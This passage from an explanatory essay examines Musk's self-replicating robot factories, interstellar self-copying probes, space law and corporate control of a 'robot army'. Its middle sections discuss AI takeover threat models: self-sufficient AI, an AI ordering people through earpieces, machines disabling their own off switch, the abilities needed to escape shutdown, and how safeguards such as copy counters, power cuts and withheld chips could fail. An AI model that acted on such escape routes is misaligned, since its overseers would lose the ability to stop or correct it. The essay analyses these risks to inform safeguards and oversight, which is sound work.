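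It would help much less with heating rock, curing concrete or finding out how long a bearing lasts in lunar dust. Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid industrial growth to start later and proceed more slowly than rapid growth in AI, because robot technology improves more slowly than AI software and factories take longer to build than programs. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses doubling times that could eventually fall to a week. That would require machines very unlike today's, and possibly molecular manufacturing, which doesn't exist.

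Some readers of the Forethought post thought it far too cautious and expected a superintelligent AI to develop molecular manufacturing within days. If they are right, the first von Neumann machine would be microscopic, not a robot like Optimus. But such an AI would still have to run an unknown number of experiments first.

### From the Moon to the galaxy

Musk has said that these machines would eventually leave the solar system. In his August post about the million robots, he wrote that the project would help the "expansion of civilization throughout the galaxy", Webull reported. In October 2026 he said that Google co-founder Larry Page may be right about exploring the galaxy by 2100 with self-copying probes, according to the Brazilian report *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (Fraga, 2026). Exploring the whole galaxy by then is impossible, because it is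 about 100,000 light-years across and a probe that left today at the speed of light would cover only 74 light-years by 2100. At best, the exploration could have begun by then.

Robert Freitas, who later helped design NASA's lunar factory, published the first engineering study of a self-replicating probe in 1980. He began with Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship, and added a seed factory of about 443 tons. On arrival, the seed would build copies of itself and expand its industry for 500 years. That industry would then build new starships, each with its own seed. Freitas allowed so much time because a starship is far harder to make than a factory. Daedalus would have burned about 50,000 tons of fuel, some of it helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere, just to fly past its target, and a probe that has to stop needs much more.

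Robots and solar panels couldn't do this alone, because sunlight between the stars is far too weak to power them. The probe would also have to carry every part it couldn't make. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a more modest probe that would copy 70% of its mass and bring its chips and solar cells from Earth. The supply of those parts it launched with would limit the number of copies.

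Across a galaxy, travel limits growth more than copying does. Suppose probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light, travel ten light-years at a time, and stop for 500 years to build, so that each doubling takes 600 years. Going from one probe to one for every star would take only about 38 doublings, or 23,000 years, but even light needs longer than that to cross the galaxy. The probes would reach the far side in about 4.5 million years.

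That is a short time compared with the age of the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years. The Sun is only 4.6 billion years old, so other civilizations could have had a head start of billions of years. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that if even one had launched self-copying probes, nothing would have stopped their spread, and they should be here by now. Since nobody has seen any, he titled his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, describes the dispute that followed in *Physics Today*.

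The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had, if anything, underestimated how fast the probes would multiply. A 443-ton seed needs only about 120 doublings to outweigh the galaxy, so unchecked probes would by now have consumed most of it. They argued that any civilization able to build such probes would see the danger, refuse to build them, and destroy any it found. If so, the probes are absent because other civilizations are prudent, not because there are none.

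Their reply works only if every civilization reaches the same conclusion, or if the careful ones catch every mistake by the others. A single exception is enough for Tipler's argument, but the argument also assumes that people would have noticed the probes. Freitas argued in 1983 that probes which copied themselves modestly would be hard to detect, and astronomers have examined very little of the asteroid belt closely enough to find a dormant machine. Tipler's argument is therefore decent evidence against probes that consume everything in their path, but much weaker evidence against probes that copy themselves modestly.

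It also assumes that such probes are possible to build. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls them far beyond present capabilities and says a Mars rover is still a long way from even the simplest bacterium, which can at least grow. If Musk is right that people could have self-copying industry within decades, older civilizations should have managed it long ago, and the lack of any sign of them becomes harder to explain. A working self-copying factory on the Moon would make it much less likely that others failed because self-copying was too hard, but it would not settle the dispute, because the factory wouldn't have to travel between stars.

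## Who would control machines that copy themselves

Sagan and Newman thought a careful civilization would refuse to build self-copying probes, because it could not be sure of stopping them. The same worry applies to self-copying factories. Every AI system today depends on people to make its chips, run its power stations and replace its broken parts, so people could stop it by refusing to do this work. They would lose that option if robots did all these jobs.

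This dependence also gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. AI Impacts, a research group, has argued that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, since people run the power plants it needs. Even a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, has this reason if it needs to keep running to achieve those goals.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as fully self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, includes in this definition the mines, chip plants, power stations and robots that the population would need. The definition is close to Musk's August description of a system that copies itself "entirely from local materials", though Musk treats such a system as a goal and Cotra treats it as a milestone on the way to a possible AI takeover.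 Cotra notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar milestone in 2025. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published that year, a misaligned AI gets people to provide the infrastructure it needs.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands or run for years without expensive repairs. He also thinks much of what chipmakers know isn't written down, so if they all vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is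 profitable, and that capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Tesla's experience supports both of them, since Optimus has unreliable hands and can't yet generalize to new tasks.

Even if Lee is right about the timing, AI's dependence on people is only a partial safeguard. Cotra points out that AI systems might take over the world while still needing people for physical work. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society by giving people orders through earpieces, though he thought it would need tens of millions of them. An AI that misjudged its own needs, or didn't care about surviving, could also do enormous harm.

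The safeguard of machines needing people to build their replacements would probably disappear on Earth first, because robots are likely to start building robots there. A lunar factory would also be too far away for anyone to easily go and disconnect it. Orbital data centers raise a milder form of the same problem, because they have their own solar power but would wear out within years if people stopped replacing them.

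### Whether anyone could pull the plug

In 1980 the NASA team considered what it called the "unpluggability problem". A misbehaving machine gets harder to switch off as people come to rely on it, though they often assume they can always do so. The team asked whether anyone could unplug all the computers then in use, or the Social Security Administration. A sufficiently capable machine might also find its own off switch and disable it.

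The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to escape shutdown. It would have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs, and rebuild or rewire its own hardware. A machine that lacked even one of these probably couldn't escape, but the team did not know whether all four would be enough.

That offers little reassurance about the machines Musk describes. AI systems already write programs. Robots that maintain themselves on another world would have to inspect and rebuild their own hardware and form new concepts for unforeseen problems. The abilities they would need to work "by themselves" are therefore much the same as those that would let them evade shutdown. They wouldn't necessarily use them that way, but the team thought such machines might need primitive survival instincts, which would give them a motive.

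Building in a permanent rule against harming people might not work either. Clever software can get around hardware restrictions, and a robot that is good with tools might rewire itself. The team thought good behaviour was nearly impossible to guarantee. But it expected, without offering evidence, that people could teach machines right from wrong and that machines would probably follow a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

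### When copies differ from their parents

Copying can also spread a fault. NASA's simplest example is a machine that neglects its other work to make more copies of itself, and whose copies do the same. Suppose ordinary factories use half their output for copying and grow by 50% a year, while faulty ones use all of it and double each year. If one factory in a thousand is faulty at the start, half will be faulty after about 24 years.

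The team thought more complicated behaviour could spread in the same way, without anyone programming it. Machines that happened to help their own kind and dismantle unrelated machines would leave more copies than others. Machines that faked the signs of kinship could then get free repairs and energy, which would favour machines able to detect the fakes.

Engineers can guard well against accidental changes, because they can check digital instructions far more reliably than cells check DNA. A 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of missing a random error. A machine could refuse to start any copy that failed the check.

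Learning is harder to control, because designers want it. Robots would have to adapt to the Moon, and a neural network that keeps learning there will gradually diverge from the one engineers tested. If new robots inherit what older ones have learned, a checksum will preserve bad lessons along with good ones. Operators could install the original network in each new robot, but then every robot would have to learn its job from the beginning. They could also send each update to Earth for testing, which would be safer but slower.

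### Safeguards and what they cost

NASA's first proposal was to put a limit in the machines' instructions. For example, each machine could carry a counter that drops by one in both parent and copy whenever the parent reproduces, and stop reproducing when the counter reaches zero. If the first machine's counter starts at ten, the population can't exceed 1,024. Limiting each machine to two copies would not work, because the population would still double every generation.

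The team also suggested a radio signal from Earth that would cut the factory's main power supply. It thought this would be fairly easy, because a factory generates power in a few places, whereas every cell in an animal makes its own energy. Musk's robots could keep running on their batteries after the cut, but these would run down within a day. The shutdown signal would need a secret code, so that the machines could obey it and ignore false commands from hackers or faulty machines nearby.

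A supplier could also limit copying without sending the machines a signal, by making them depend on an imported part. The NASA team imagined selling a "mule", a factory that could make goods but lacked something it needed to reproduce. It also foresaw a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the missing ability, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long. On the Moon the missing part could be the chips, which SpaceX plans to import and could withhold. But chips are light, so they would be easy to stockpile or smuggle.

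The last approach is to keep the building instructions outside the machines. In a "broadcast architecture", which researchers proposed for microscopic machines, an outside transmitter sends the instructions as the machines need them. In von Neumann's terms, the tape that holds the instructions stays on Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, the 1980 factory could have worked partly this way, with people on Earth supplying much of the information. Unlike a microscopic machine, a robot with a modern computer could record the broadcast and reuse it, so the operators would have to withhold something different for each copy, such as a code that starts the new robot's computer.

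| Safeguard | What the machines lose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copy counter | Growth beyond a fixed number | A fault or a rewrite resets the counter |
| Remote power cut | Freedom from outside commands | The machines block the signal or find other power |
| Imported chips | The ability to make every part locally | Stockpiles, smuggling or a local chip plant |
| Broadcast instructions | The ability to reproduce without contact | The machines record the instructions |

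Each of these makes the machines less able to act by themselves. The counter interferes least, since the machines can reproduce freely until it reaches zero. Because the lunar factory in SpaceX's filings imports its chips, it would not be a von Neumann machine, but it would be easier to control than the one in Musk's posts.

Operators would be tempted to remove the safeguards, because a Martian factory that needed instructions from Earth would stop reproducing for about two weeks whenever Mars passed behind the Sun. Settlers would have a stronger reason to remove them, since anyone on Earth who could shut down their factory might also be able to cut off their air.

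### What carries over from gray goo

Many people's fear of self-copying machines comes from "gray goo", the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 name for microscopic replicators that escape control and consume living things. In one of his examples, a replicator copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so after ten hours there are more than 68 billion.

Factories like NASA's would be far less dangerous in this respect. With a doubling time of a year, they would take 36 years to complete the doublings that Drexler's replicator completes in ten hours. They also could not use plants or animals as raw material, and each would be big enough to notice easily. People would have years to notice a problem, but that would help only if they could still do something about it.

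NASA warned that replicators weighing roughly 100 kilograms to 10 tons could be harder to stop than factories, since they would behave more like a population of animals. It considered using "predator" machines to hunt the replicators and take them apart, though people would have to control the predators too. An Optimus weighs 70 kilograms, but it can't reproduce without a factory, so the factory is what people would need to control.

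Drexler later said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators, because machines fixed in place inside a small factory would be simpler and more efficient. This argument fits robot factories on Earth, which can buy parts and power, better than it fits a distant colony, which is largely meant to be independent. Drexler also considered arms control a far greater issue than an accident. That concern applies fully to robots, because an industry that can double its output of robots can do the same with weapons.

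The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published safety guidelines for nanotechnology in 2000. It recommended several of the safeguards described above, including dependence on artificial "vitamins" and on broadcast instructions. It also said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Musk's August definition describes a machine that copies itself in such an environment, on any sufficiently large planet or moon.

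### Musk and the "robot army"

Most of these safeguards leave some people on Earth able to stop the machines, so it matters who those people are. In Musk's plan they would work for Tesla and SpaceX, and he runs both companies.

Musk raised the subject of control himself on Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025. eWeek's *Elon Musk Wants $1 Trillion to Build Tesla’s Robot Army* quotes him asking whether shareholders could later remove him if he built "this enormous robot army", and saying he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over it. He was asking shareholders to approve a pay award that could raise his stake from about 13% to about 25%. He has said this would give him more votes, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane".

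The award consists of twelve blocks of shares, each worth 1% of the company, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). To earn a block, Musk has to reach a target for Tesla's market value and one of twelve operational targets. One operational target is delivering a million robots, the same number as in his August post. If Tesla had delivered them and was worth $2 trillion, he would earn the first 1%, though he could also earn it by meeting a different operational target. He could vote those shares immediately but would not own them outright until 2033 at the earliest.

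ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, opposed the award, according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). SHARE (2025), which represents responsible investors, also urged shareholders to vote against it, arguing that Tesla's declining performance showed a need for better oversight. Musk called the two advisers "corporate terrorists" and said that index funds follow their recommendations too readily. Shareholders approved the award in November 2025 with about 77% of the votes cast for or against.

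Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army* (2025) objected that people must be able to remove anyone who controls an army. The article is openly hostile to Musk, but he accepts the principle and says shareholders should be able to fire him. The dispute is over whether shareholders could fire him in practice if he held a quarter of the votes and most of the others supported him.

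A merger with SpaceX could matter more than the award, because Musk already has voting control of SpaceX. In October 2026 the boards of both companies formed special committees to explore a deal, as Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*. It would be the largest corporate merger ever, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). If the combined company kept SpaceX's voting structure, Musk would have the control over the robots that he told Tesla's shareholders he didn't need, but the companies have not announced any terms. Occhino (2026), in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*, cited pension funds, a federal judge and workplace-safety data as evidence that Musk already faces few restraints at his companies.

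A merger might also let Musk earn part of the award without delivering any robots. If control of Tesla changes, only its market value counts, and the operational targets no longer apply. Pearl (2026), in *Insiders Reportedly Say Tesla-SpaceX Merger Must Close Before Trump Leaves Office*, called the merger a potential loophole worth around $1 trillion to Musk. But to earn the full award this way, Musk would need a price of $8.5 trillion for Tesla, and Occhino valued the two companies together at $3.5 trillion. At that valuation, Musk would earn at most three of the twelve blocks and forfeit the rest.

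Having one person in charge might make a quick shutdown easier, but nobody could overrule that person if he refused to order one or misused the robots. Splitting control would reduce this risk. For example, each batch of new robots could require start-up codes from both the company and a government agency.

### Who is responsible under space law

Governments already have a duty to supervise such a factory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and more than 110 other countries have joined, makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities, including those on the Moon and Mars. The United States would therefore answer to other countries for a factory that SpaceX or Tesla built there.

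A government would struggle to supervise machines that nobody could stop, so regulators could reasonably require an off switch before approving them. In the United States, the FCC licenses radio links and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but no agency has traditionally had clear authority over what a private machine does after it lands. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for approving new kinds of space activity. SpaceX's 2020 terms of service for Starlink called Mars a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority, but the Outer Space Treaty doesn't let a company opt out of government supervision this way.

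The Outer Space Treaty makes countries liable for damage by objects they launch, but its drafters didn't foresee copies built from lunar rock, which no country launched. The country that launched the original robot might argue that it isn't liable for the copies, although it would still be responsible for the company's activities. Ownership is clearer, since the treaty protects ownership of objects that people land or build on another world. NASA identified a harder case on Earth, where a leased factory might build copies from another country's soil, and both the factory's owner and the company leasing it could claim them.

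The treaty also bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or Mars, including "by means of use or occupation". A US law from 2015 nevertheless lets American companies own the materials they extract. The United States and dozens of other countries have also signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles under which mining is not in itself a territorial claim.

That distinction is easy to maintain for one mine but harder for a factory that spreads. If NASA's factory doubled its area every year, it would cover about 12 square kilometres after ten years, nearly 12,000 after twenty, and the whole Moon in its 32nd year. Long before that, it could occupy all the best-lit ridges near the south pole without anyone claiming to own them. The treaty guarantees other countries free access to all areas, but it has no rule for sharing a ridge that a factory already covers. The NASA team expected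 other countries to see such a factory as an American attempt to seize part of the "common heritage of all mankind", and asked whether some areas should be off limits.

Countries must also avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and consult other countries before doing anything that might seriously interfere with their work. The NASA team worried that small gas leaks from millions of factories on the Moon could create a thin atmosphere, which could disrupt mass drivers and any manufacturing that needs a vacuum, including other countries'.

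On Mars the main concern is microbes from Earth, which could harm any native life or make it impossible to tell whether there ever was any. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes planetary protection rules that are not legally binding, but NASA applies them to its own missions. The rules generally allow a Mars lander up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. A Starship carrying 100 tons of Optimus robots would hold about 1,400 robots, so each could have only about 210 spores, even if the ship had none.

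Robots made on Mars might carry fewer microbes at first, since furnaces kill them, but they could pick up more from the machines that built them. COSPAR has stricter rules for places where Earth life might grow, and a factory that melted ice for water could create such places as it spread. Settlers would bring far more microbes than the robots, because nobody can remove all the microbes from a person. Scientists who want to search an uncontaminated Mars for life will have to do much of that work before Musk's million colonists arrive.
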